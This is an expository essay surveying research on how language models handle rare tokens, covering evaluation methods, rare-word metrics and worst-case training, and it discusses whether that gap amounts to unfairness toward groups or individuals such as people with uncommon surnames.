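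Some of this pattern, which looks like the opposite of neglecting rare words, would appear between any two rankings that agree imperfectly, because the top answer in one can only move down in the other. Cloze tests also measure unlikely words poorly, since a word with a true probability of one in 10,000 will rarely come up among a few hundred answers. And people are imperfect predictors of text. Oh and colleagues found that large models match human reading times less well than smaller ones do, mainly because they predict rare words more accurately than human readers do.

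### Rare words in grammatical tests

Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing two sentences instead of measuring loss. White and Arase (March 2026), in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, presented the first version of FreqBLiMP, which replaces words in existing pairs of sentences. For example, the pair "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man" becomes "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator". Both new sentences contain "revitalized" and "procurator", so the difficulty of predicting those words mostly cancels out in the comparison.

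The common words in this version occur between once in 10,000 and once in 250,000 words, and the very rare ones between once in 10 million and once in 63 million. Replacing the original words with other common ones lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.797 to 0.725. Using very rare words instead lowered it only to 0.708, although the probability of the sentences again dropped sharply. The first drop was about four times as large as the second. Random replacements produce odd sentences, and this oddness seems to have mattered more than rarity.

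The average losses in the fuller version of September 2026 are small, but some individual losses are large. When White and Arase asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy on one type of passive sentence was 15 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Accuracy fell by 18 points on a test that can depend on whether "himself" or "herself" suits a noun such as "songster" or "bhikkhuni". On some other constructions, accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points, perhaps because rare words removed misleading associations.

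People also did worse with rare words. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs, most of them from constructions where the models had got worse. On those constructions, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, counting only the pairs they felt able to judge. They answered "cannot decide" 32.5% of the time with the rarest words, up from 15.6%, and more than half of those times they said it was because they didn't know a word. Some of the generated sentences were also ambiguous. When White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two of the three people had chosen the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

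Good results on these tests do not show that excess loss is small. A model could give both sentences in a pair a tenth of their true probability and still rank them correctly.

### Why small models do much worse

A similar test produced far larger drops. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small models, eight trained on 10 million words and eight on 100 million. One task swaps words between two sentences, so that "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become sentences about a sleeping boat and a sailing cat. The model should assign higher probability to the original sentences. Other tasks swap forms of the same word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or break agreement between a noun and another word.

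A larger model wrote the sentences and helped check that the task was fair. For the word-meaning task, the researchers took a sentence from the training text and replaced the rare word with the invented word "blick". They kept the item only if the larger model could work out from that sentence where "blick" belonged. So the small models had, in principle, seen enough to answer correctly.

Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points between words seen at least 512 times in training and the rarest ones:

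| Task | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Overall | 20.8 | 16.3 |

The contrast with FreqBLiMP arises partly because "rare" can refer to a word's relative frequency in text or to the number of times a model has seen it. A word that occurs once in 100 million words has about the same relative frequency as the rarest words in FreqBLiMP, but the small models saw it exactly once. Large models train on trillions of words. If their training text resembles the text used to estimate the frequencies, a word with a frequency of one in 63 million would occur about 16,000 times in each trillion words, which is plenty of examples for learning how to use it.

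Algayres and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words handled the rarest words better than models trained on 10 million, even when those words had occurred equally often in both training sets. Presumably the extra text taught the models more about the surrounding words, which made each example of a rare word more useful.

Rarity hurt performance most on tests of meaning and least on tests of agreement, probably because a model can often get agreement right without having learned the noun. If the tokenizer splits "archivists" into "archivist" and "s", the model can rely on the plural ending, which is very common. In a separate comparison, models that process text one character at a time did best on the grammatical tasks, while models with larger vocabularies generally did better on meaning. Splitting rare words into pieces can therefore help with their grammar even if it makes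 their meaning harder to learn. But the small models still lost 8 to 13 points on agreement alone, so the difference between grammar and meaning cannot explain everything.

The effect of model size is harder to separate from that of training data, because the models in LongTail-Swap had few parameters, roughly 125 to 150 million, and were trained on little text. For grammar, size seems to matter little once there is enough text. In the March version of FreqBLiMP, Llama-3.2-1B lost 1.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight times as many parameters, lost 1.7.

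For meaning, a model's size may matter more. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters that had been compressed by storing each parameter less precisely. The models had to use 429 rare English words in sentences and define them. At the strongest compression, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before, while those above about 3 billion mostly kept theirs. The number of parameters predicted the damage much better than the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary.

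The small models usually kept using the words after losing the definitions. Before compression, one correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, but afterward it wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The sentence counted as a success on the usage task, which checked only whether the word appeared. Singh and colleagues also tested common words, and in all eight small models in this comparison, definitions of rare words worsened more than definitions of common ones. Compression damages knowledge that a model already has, so these results do not show how well a small model learns rare words.

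## How can the gap be measured without knowing whom it affects?

Developers seldom know who wrote a text or who will use a model, so most measures of the token gap use only the text and the model's predictions. Some weight each distinct word equally, and others use only the cases where the model does worst. These measures can reveal gaps hidden by an average, but they do not identify the people affected, and a bad score may be due to garbled text rather than a neglected minority.

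### What averages conceal

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, tested how much standard scores change when a system makes the same serious mistake every time. They used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. They treated one caption per photograph as the output of an imaginary captioning system and scored it against the other four. Then they replaced every "woman" with "man" and scored the captions again:

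| Metric | Original captions | "Man" for every "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.96 | 19.63 |
| METEOR | 24.41 | 24.15 |
| CIDEr | 0.896 | 0.889 |
| ROUGE-L | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| BERTScore | 0.551 | 0.549 |

BLEU, the best known of these metrics, counts the short word sequences that the output shares with the human captions. A developer could easily mistake a drop of 0.33 BLEU points for noise, even though the system now describes every woman as a man.

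"Woman" makes up 0.54% of the words in the captions, so it is not a rare word. Rarer words affect the score less. When Caglayan and colleagues blanked out every word that occurred fewer than 30 times in the training captions, BLEU fell by only 0.16 points, although this removed 1.44% of the words. The other captions probably seldom contained the same rare word, so removing it lost few matches.

Blanking out "a", which makes up 16.7% of the words, cut BLEU from 19.95 to 9.20. Blanking out the same number of randomly chosen content words cut it only to 13.63, even though "a" carries almost no meaning. METEOR and BERTScore, which give some credit for similar meaning, fell slightly further when the content words were missing than when "a" was.

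Common words similarly dominate average loss. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and computer code and found that a few very common vocabulary items account for most of the loss because they occur so often, even though the model predicts each occurrence fairly well.

### One example, four measures

Suppose that a text of 100 tokens contains only three types, and that two models have the following losses on them:

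| Type | Occurrences | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Uncommon | 9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Rare | 1 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Which model is better depends on the measure:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.25 | 1.274 |
| Token-balanced loss | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Loss on the worst type | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Average loss on the worst tenth of occurrences | 3.5 | 2.84 |

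A developer who looks only at average loss will choose model A. Model B is worse by 0.1 nats on each of the 90 common occurrences, which adds up to 9 nats, and its gains on the other ten occurrences add up to only 6.6 nats.

Model B is better on the other three measures. The worst tenth consists of the nine uncommon occurrences and the rare one, so model A's score is (9 × 3.0 + 8.0) / 10 = 3.5. The rare type has 1% of the weight in the average loss, a tenth in the worst-tenth measure and a third in the token-balanced loss. The ranking also depends on the fraction chosen, since model B is better on the worst tenth and the worst half, but model A is better on any fraction above 76%.

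None of these figures separates excess loss from the loss that even a perfect model would have.

### Counting the types a model gets right

Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, proposed measures that give more weight to rare words. They were concerned that models which favour common words produce dull, repetitive text. They also wanted to compare models that use different tokenizers, which perplexity per token does not allow. One model may need three predictions to produce "velociraptor" and another five, and it is hard to tell from the perplexity of the pieces whether either model would have produced the whole word.

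They therefore joined each model's predicted pieces into whole words and counted a prediction as correct if the model's first choice was the word that came next. They reported accuracy separately for words of high, medium and low frequency, along with a measure of variety:

type coverage = types predicted correctly at least once / types in the test text

If "the" makes up 20% of the words in a text, a model that always predicts "the" is right 20% of the time but never gets any other word right.

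Dudy and Bedrick tested four models after training each of them further on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103:

| Model | Accuracy | Type coverage | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.6% | 26.6% | 34.8 |
| GPT | 29.4% | 16.0% | 37.9 |
| RoBERTa | 28.2% | 24.7% | 42.2 |
| BERT | 22.1% | 15.6% | 50.7 |

GPT had slightly better accuracy and perplexity than RoBERTa, but RoBERTa got far more types right. Even GPT-2, which did best overall, covered only 50% of the types with at least 1,000 training occurrences, 14% of those with 100 to 999, and 7% of those with 10 to 99.

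These percentages exaggerate the neglect of rare words, because a model has more chances to predict a common type correctly at least once. A model that was right 5% of the time on every type would cover 92% of the types that occur 50 times in the test text, but only 5% of those that occur once. Type coverage also counts only the model's first choice. If "cat" is always more likely than "lynx", even a perfect model will never cover "lynx". When Dudy and Bedrick accepted any of GPT-2's ten best guesses, its coverage rose to 47.3%. Type coverage is therefore better suited to comparing models on the same text than to judging how badly any one of them does on rare words. Loss by frequency group, which Jaiswal and colleagues reported, avoids the problem with first choices because it depends on the probability of the correct token, even when another token is more likely.

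Dudy and Bedrick also tested whether models represent the meaning of rare words. For example, the sentence "which dog has longer hair?" is closer in meaning to the same question about a poodle than to the same question about a cat. They built 50 sets of sentences like these around rare words and 50 around common ones, and used BERTScore to compare the models' internal vectors for the sentences. BERT's vectors identified the closer sentence in 40 of the common-word sets but only 14 of the rare-word sets, and RoBERTa's did so in 39 and 11. Guessing would have been right in about 25 of each, so the vectors did worse than chance on rare words, perhaps because they partly reflect how common a word is.

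Dudy and Bedrick call this "something of a 'toy' experiment", and LongTail-Swap later tested knowledge of rare words on a larger scale. Dudy and Bedrick conclude that the bias towards frequent words makes models "unfair towards some words". But words have no interests, so a fairness complaint also needs evidence about the people who use them.

### Macro-averaged F1

Translation scores have the same bias towards common words. A system gains more BLEU points by translating "if" and "and" correctly than by translating "xylophone" correctly. In *Macro-Average* (Gowda, Lignos and colleagues, 2021), the proposed remedy is a score called macro-averaged F1, or macro-F1. It starts from two quantities for each type:

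precision = correct uses / all uses in the system's translation

recall = correct uses / all uses in the human translation

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all types, while micro-F1 weights each type by its frequency. Suppose the human translation contains "xylophone" three times and the system produces it twice, both times in the right sentence. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. That 0.8 counts as much toward macro-F1 as the system's F1 on "the".

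Gowda and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments of nine systems that turn database entries into English. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposites. For judgments of meaning, τ was 0.72 for macro-F1, 0.61 for micro-F1 and 0.50 for BLEU. For fluency, macro-F1 had the lowest agreement at 0.22, against 0.44 for BLEU, though with so few systems neither figure was statistically significant. One would expect this pattern, because rare words tend to carry a sentence's meaning while common words provide its grammatical structure.

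Macro-F1 also had an advantage in a practical task, which used English queries to search documents translated from Lithuanian, Pashto and Bulgarian. In five of six settings, it was the best predictor of which translation system would produce the best search results. In a second test, with Czech and German, it was about as good as the other scores.

Macro-F1 can also separate systems with nearly equal BLEU scores. Gowda and colleagues compared two French-to-English systems, one trained on translated sentences and one trained without them. The first scored 31.1 on BLEU and 41.6 on macro-F1, while the second scored 31.2 and 33.6. The system trained on translated sentences also had the higher macro-F1 in the other five translation directions. For one German sentence about a politician's career, the system trained without translations left out the second half and wrote that "Labour joined Labour".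 This sentence counted slightly in that system's favour on BLEU and clearly against it on macro-F1.

Equal weighting has drawbacks too. Many types in a short text occur only once, so a single word can decide a type's whole score. A misspelling counts as a new type with a score of zero, and a correct synonym counts as an error. Gowda and colleagues warn against using macro-F1 to judge fluency, and note that it needs a good way to find word boundaries in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words. They also warn that frequency-weighted scores could lead to "marginalization of rare types", but their experiments do not examine which people use those types.

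### The worst fraction of cases

Another approach ignores types and looks at the cases with the highest loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that originated in finance, does this for a chosen fraction α:

CVaR = average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss

In the three-type example, the CVaR at α = 0.1 was 3.5 for model A and 2.84 for model B.

CVaR is relevant to fairness because it sets an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the cases, even if nobody knows the group exists. For example, a group that contributes a tenth of the text cannot have a higher average loss than the worst tenth of the text. The limit may be far above the group's actual loss, however, because the worst tenth usually includes difficult cases from every group.

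Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a similar guarantee to train models. Their method belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means training a model for the worst case among many possible mixes of the data. To protect any group that makes up at least a fraction α of users, they let the mix differ from the actual data by up to (1/α − 1)² on a standard statistical measure, the chi-squared divergence. This limit is 16 for groups of at least a fifth and 81 for groups of at least a tenth. In practice, the method comes down to choosing a threshold η and minimising

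average of max(loss − η, 0)²

With a threshold of 2, losses of 1, 3 and 6 contribute 0, 1 and 16. Losses below the threshold have no effect, and the largest losses dominate.

Hashimoto and colleagues also worried about a feedback loop. If a model serves a minority badly, its members may stop using it, which leaves less of their data for training the next version. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, a model trained the ordinary way started with similar accuracy for both. One group then lost a few more users than the other by chance, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared. With robust training, accuracy for the worse-off group stayed at about 80%.

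The researchers then tested the method on people, using an autocomplete system for tweets. They took examples of African-American English and Standard American English from a dataset of 366,361 tweets with statistical estimates of the writers' backgrounds. They trained ten simple models that predicted each word from the previous one, and paid workers to retype tweets using these models. From 1,000 survey responses, they estimated how satisfaction and use would change over time. Robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority did slightly worse.

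Workers' comments suggested that they valued having slang completed more than having common words completed. If so, average loss understates what some rare words are worth to users. However, the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, because the researchers assigned it by giving them tweets to copy. The researchers also needed group labels to find out whether the minority had benefited, although the training method did not need them.

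Hashimoto and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a minority from a set of outliers. If someone submitted deliberately strange text, the method would treat it as a group to protect. They also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where the cases with the highest loss may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination.

### When the worst cases are nonsense

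Outliers are a severe problem in language modelling. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from a case where ordinary training neglects a minority of the text. A model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When only 10% of the training text was reviews and the rest was news, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43.

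Minimising CVaR over sentences rewards the model for predicting invalid sentences. The sentences with the highest loss include typing errors, fragments and other text almost nobody would write, and the model can lower its loss on them only by making them more probable. Because probabilities must add up to one, valid sentences then become less probable. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a language of six sentences, one ungrammatical and extremely rare. If α is small enough, the solution that minimises CVaR gives each sentence a probability of one sixth. In their experiment, this version of CVaR pushed perplexity above 80. LeBrun and colleagues later found that ordinary training already gives garbled sentences too much probability, which this method would increase further.

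Oren and colleagues automatically grouped sentences into ten topics based on which words tend to occur together. They then trained the model for the worst mix of topics instead of the worst sentences, and limited each topic to at most 1/α times its share of the training text. With α = 0.2, a topic that makes up 10% of the text can count for at most 50% of the mix. Nonsense matters less with this method because it is a small part of any topic.

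The other change deals with topics that are hard to predict even for a perfect model. Suppose that a model's average loss per sentence is 60 nats on news and 40 on reviews, while the lowest possible losses are 55 and 25. News has the higher loss, but the model could improve by only 5 nats there, compared with 15 on reviews. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline for each topic:

topic CVaR = highest value, over the permitted mixes, of Σ (weight of topic) × (loss on topic − baseline for topic)

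This is CVaR applied to an estimate of excess loss. The baseline comes from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. That model's loss is well above the lowest possible loss, but the method works as long as the difference is about the same for every topic.

When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training text. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, and the model did worse on reviews. When the training text consisted only of reviews, so that there was no neglect to correct, the most cautious setting raised perplexity by about 2 points.

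These results concern rare kinds of text and may not extend to rare words. Oren and colleagues replaced names with general labels and built the vocabulary from the 10,000 most frequent words in each collection, which removed many rare tokens. Their examples also suggest that averaging over a topic can hide poor performance on some of its texts. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than ordinary training to typical comments about food and service, but it did worse on a review that described an accident and a rescue.

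Grouping text by its source has similar pitfalls. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers in one collection and 14 on academic papers in another. The two collections overlap in subject, so the difference probably comes from how their creators processed the files. A worst-case method could place much of its weight on a formatting problem like this.

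### Later worst-case methods

More recent methods mostly use these ideas to train models, not to measure fairness. *DoReMi* (2023) chooses the pre-training mix by giving more weight to sources where a small model's loss most exceeds that of a reference model. The reference model serves much the same purpose as the baseline in topic CVaR, but it is a stronger model.

*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies CVaR to individual tokens. The method drops the easiest sequences in each batch, then trains only on the harder tokens in the rest, which are often rare or ambiguous. It keeps more of the data than the plain version that failed for Oren and colleagues. Each stage discards only the easiest 5% to 20%, so the model still learns from most ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained this way averaged 39.4% on nine tests, compared with 38.5% after ordinary training.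 The method needed fewer calculations to reach a given loss but took about twice as long, because current chips handle such irregular work poorly. These results are overall averages, so they do not show whether the rarest tokens benefited.

The newest of these methods, *TPO* (2026), applies worst-case training to the post-training stage in which a model learns human preferences from pairs of better and worse answers. It accounts for changes in the prompts and in the weights of different groups, and for the possibility that some recorded preferences would be reversed.

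CVaR has also been used to evaluate chatbots, in *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026). The researchers gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three models (two of them among the eleven) rate the answers for harm, and averaged the worst 5% for each model, or about 45 prompts. They argue that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but their main results rank the models almost identically by average and by worst case. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places, with averages of 0.463 and 0.449 and worst-case scores of 3.50 and 3.78. On these prompts, the worst-case measure added little to the comparison between models, although it can still show how bad a model's worst answers are.

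Some methods require the developer to identify groups first. *CTC-DRO* (2025) reduces differences between languages in speech recognition, building on a standard method that minimises the highest average loss of any group. Language is convenient to group by because a developer can usually identify it from the data. Grouping by language also allows tokenizer parity tests, which compare how many tokens the same text takes in different languages.

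*RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by the words they contain, so a sentence with religious terms goes in a religion group and one with gendered language goes in a gender group. This requires no information about individuals, but the groups don't identify who wrote a sentence or who will read it. For example, a sentence about a mosque could come from a worshipper or a news agency.

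## When does a gap between tokens wrong a person?

A gap between tokens wrongs a person only if it makes a model work worse for that person and someone could reasonably have prevented this. Anyone who calls the gap unfair has to show how it affects people and why those people had a claim to better performance.

### What counts as harm

Most fairness research on language technology builds on a distinction between allocational and representational harm, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew in 2017. Crawford presented it that year in her keynote "The Trouble with Bias". *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) says an allocational harm occurs when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly among social groups. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays some groups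 less favourably than others, insults them, or behaves as if they did not exist. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) still quotes the 2020 definition, but warns that its meaning is open to dispute across languages and cultures.

A system can also work less well for some people, which is called a quality-of-service harm. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), which introduces a toolkit for checking the fairness of AI systems, gives the example of facial recognition that often fails on people with particular skin tones. The toolkit's current guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, adds that this harm can occur even if the system withholds no opportunity, resource or information.

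The token gap most resembles a quality-of-service harm, although researchers classify such harms differently. Blodgett and colleagues counted differences in performance between groups as a kind of representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category, "capability fairness", which requires a model's performance to be equal or "justifiably different" across groups. The exception for justifiable differences matters because even a perfect model would have a higher loss on some people's writing than on others'.

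*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, lists alienation, extra labour and the loss of the service's benefits among the harms of worse service. One user of voice technology described the labour: "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." Someone whose surname a chatbot keeps misspelling does similar work with every letter it drafts. Microsoft points out that even mild harms can add up to a heavy burden, or make people feel singled out.

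One error can also cause several kinds of harm. Suppose a model garbles the surname in a job application. The applicant gets worse service, and suffers an allocational harm if the employer discards the application as a result. If the model replaces the surname with a more common one, as though the real one did not exist, the harm is representational too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that worse service will lead to unequal wages as models spread through workplaces.

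### Harms that wrong nobody

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) takes the distinction between harms and wrongs from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is unjust treatment through a morally indefensible act or omission. A justified layoff harms a worker without wronging them. If a company's hiring program rejects an applicant for belonging to a protected group, the company wrongs the applicant, but perhaps doesn't harm them if they have a job they prefer elsewhere.

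Diberardino and colleagues also discuss earthquakes, which can harm people but cannot wrong them, whereas those responsible for inadequate building codes can wrong them. Similarly, nobody is to blame for Zipf's law, under which most words are rare. But developers choose the training text, the tokenizer and the tests that a model must pass before release, so any wrong would lie in those choices.

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain which behaviours were harmful, to whom, or why. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The weight decay paper by Pinto and colleagues also does not explain who is harmed or why.

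### The case for calling the gap unfair

Pinto and colleagues base their fairness claim on the idea that common tokens reflect the language of majorities, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose a majority writes 99% of the training text and a minority writes 1%, and each group has its own word that it uses once per 1,000 words. The majority's word makes up about one in 1,000 words of the text, and the minority's one in 100,000. Training gives the majority's word 99 times as much weight, although each word may matter equally to the people who use it. Neglecting rare tokens would therefore tend to disadvantage minorities.

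The best reply is that this shows that words peculiar to minorities tend to be rare, but not that rare words tend to belong to minorities. One of Pinto and colleagues' illustrations counts every type below the 99th percentile of frequency as low-frequency. That cut-off makes 99% of the vocabulary rare, and so much of the vocabulary can hardly be the language of a minority.

Another argument concerns accountability. A developer who looks only at average loss will not notice a gap on rare tokens, and a user who gets a poor answer sees a single mistake and cannot tell that the same thing happens to others like them. Because neither can see the pattern, people cannot contest it, which makes the gap worse than an equally large defect that everyone knows about.

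However, a gap that nobody has noticed may still be harmless, and the natural remedy is to look for it. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues) discusses evaluations that report performance separately for different groups of people. Outsiders can run such evaluations too. The audit in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) requires only the ability to send a chatbot questions. The accountability argument is strongest against a developer who could easily have run such a test and did not, because Feinberg's definition of a wrong includes omissions.

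Not intending to neglect minorities is not a complete defence either. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a rule that is neutral on its face can be discriminatory if it falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they had much to do with doing the work. The ruling did not depend on whether the company meant to discriminate.

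International human rights law contains a similar idea. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), which applies that law to content moderation by language models, notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from discriminating by language. It also cites a warning from the UN human rights office that poor performance in languages with little training data can itself be a form of discrimination. Minimising average loss is a neutral rule in the relevant sense, because it treats every occurrence of every token alike.

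A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent to harm, but it does require evidence that one group of people fares worse than another, and a gap between tokens is not enough to show that. The doctrine also allows a justification, which here could be that equal performance is impossible or would cost too much. In the United States it covers only particular areas, such as employment and housing, so it may not apply to a chatbot that merely gives some users worse answers. The Covenant binds states, while companies have a less formal responsibility to respect human rights.

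The remaining argument for unfairness is that rare words often carry the content of a sentence, as Gowda and colleagues' results suggested. In "The patient is allergic to penicillin", a nurse could guess every word but the last. Misreading one word can also do serious harm. Harvey and colleagues cite Warren Demesme, a suspect who asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg". An opinion from the Louisiana Supreme Court treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog", and so not as a request for a lawyer. A model that summarised police interviews could make the same mistake.

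This argument shows that errors on rare words can be serious, but everyone's content words are rarer than "the" and "of", so it supports better performance on rare words in general rather than a complaint by any particular group. Common words can also be decisive, as "not" is in "Do not take with alcohol". A low probability does not necessarily mean a misreading, as White and Arase's grammatical tests showed.

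### The case against

Critics can point out that rare tokens include surnames and the names of medicines, but also misspellings, pieces of web-page markup, spam, old usernames and fragments such as "rastructure". We can learn little about people from a total over all of these, and a developer who tried to improve it might work mostly on junk. Oren and colleagues' early attempt to train on the worst sentences failed largely for this reason.

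That is a good objection to treating the tail as a whole, but it does not show that every part is harmless. Someone whose pension cheque is in a sack of undelivered post has a complaint even if most of the sack is advertising. The sensible response is to sort the tail and examine the parts that matter to people.

A more legalistic objection is that rarity is not a protected trait. Discrimination laws protect people on grounds such as race, sex and religion, but not on the grounds that they use infrequent words. A word's rarity also varies from one body of text to another.

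The usual answer is that a neutral trait can stand in for a protected one. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of postal codes, which can stand in for race where a history of racial oppression has shaped who lives in which neighbourhood. Some rare tokens may stand in for ethnicity or national origin in the same way. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious way to decide how strongly an attribute must correlate with a protected one before it becomes a concern. Fairlearn avoids the phrase "protected attribute" because its scope is meant to be broader than the law's, and one of its examples of a relevant trait is whether someone is a native speaker of a particular language.

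The defence that rarity depends on the training text is also weak because the developer chose the text. If Yoruba names are rare because the developer collected few Nigerian newspapers, the developer is partly responsible for the rarity. The defence would be stronger if no more text existed.

A third group of critics would call the problem inaccuracy rather than unfairness. They would say that a model that misspells every uncommon surname is inaccurate, whoever has the surname. A common definition of fairness gives this view some support. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) reports that researchers in its field generally understand fairness as equal performance across groups of people, except where equality would make the least advantaged worse off. On that definition, an error that affects all groups equally is not unfair.

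Jakobsen and colleagues also mention an objection by Corbett-Davies and Goel, who argue that equal accuracy is a poor guide to fairness when the distributions of errors differ between groups. Suppose one group mostly writes standard contracts and another mostly writes poems. A perfect model would have a much lower loss on the contracts, because they are more predictable. Equalizing the two losses would make the model worse at contracts without helping the people who write poems.

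A problem can be both an inaccuracy and an unfairness. "Quality-of-service harm" means inaccuracy that falls mostly on one group, and Fairlearn defines unfairness by its impact, not its cause. Whether developers call a problem inaccurate or unfair also affects which errors they fix first. Someone who cares only about accuracy will start with the most frequent errors and fix errors on rare tokens last, if at all. If some of those errors fall repeatedly on the same people, fairness is a reason to fix them sooner.

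### How a large token gap becomes a small group gap

The most powerful objection is that everyone uses rare words, and that members of minorities, like everyone else, mostly use common ones. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 4% of the tokens in group one's text are rare, compared with 6% in group two's, and that the model's loss is 10 nats on rare tokens and 3 on common ones:

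| | Share of rare tokens | Contribution of rare tokens | Contribution of common tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 4% | 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 | 0.96 × 3 = 2.88 | 3.28 |
| Group two | 6% | 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 | 0.94 × 3 = 2.82 | 3.42 |

The gap between tokens is 7 nats, but the gap between the groups is only 0.14. If the model does equally well on each group's rare tokens, and equally well on each group's common tokens, the general rule is

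group gap = difference in the share of rare tokens × token gap

Here that is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 nats. Even if rare tokens made up 12% of group two's text, three times their share of group one's, the gap would be 0.56 nats.

A gap of 0.14 nats means perplexity is 15% higher for group two, which is not negligible. But even a perfect model would have part of the token gap. If 5 of the 7 nats are unavoidable, the model's own errors account for only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 nats of the gap between the groups.

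The calculation also suggests that a search for unfairness should include common tokens as well as rare ones. Suppose group two uses common words in ways the model has seldom seen, so the model's loss on them is 3.2 nats instead of 3. Group two's average loss then rises from 3.42 to 3.61 nats. The extra 0.2 nats on common tokens adds more to the group gap than the 7-nat gap between rare and common tokens did, because common tokens make up 94% of the text. A dialect can differ from the standard language largely in how it uses words such as "be" and "done", and a count of rare tokens would miss this.

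Real groups may also differ in which rare tokens they use. The rule assumes that the model does equally well on both groups' rare tokens, but a model might have a loss of 8 nats on the names of English villages and 13 on the names of Nigerian towns. Because of dilution, nobody can infer a large group gap from a large token gap, but dilution does not prove that groups receive similar service either, so researchers have to measure the groups.

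### When the rare token is someone's own name

Dilution averages the loss over all tokens, and an average is a poor guide when one token matters far more than the rest. Suppose Ms Oyelaran asks a chatbot to draft a 1,000-token letter to a landlord, and her surname is a single rare token that appears three times. If the model's loss on it is 7 nats higher than on a common token, the average loss on the letter rises by 3 × 7 / 1,000 = 0.021 nats, which is too little to notice. But if the chatbot writes "Oyelowo" all three times, she has to correct the letter before she can send it.

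The usual formal tests would miss this. Fairlearn describes a requirement called bounded group loss, which it recommends mainly against quality-of-service harms. It sets a ceiling ζ on the average loss of every group:

average loss for group *a* ≤ ζ, for every group *a*

Both groups in the example above would meet a ceiling of 3.5 nats, and so would a group whose members all had their names misspelt but otherwise received good service. Repetition makes the problem worse for the individual, because most people meet any particular rare word only once in a while but use their own surname in nearly every application, contract and medical form. If one person in 100,000 has a certain surname, a chatbot with a billion users serves about 10,000 people with that name, and each of them would face an error on it repeatedly.

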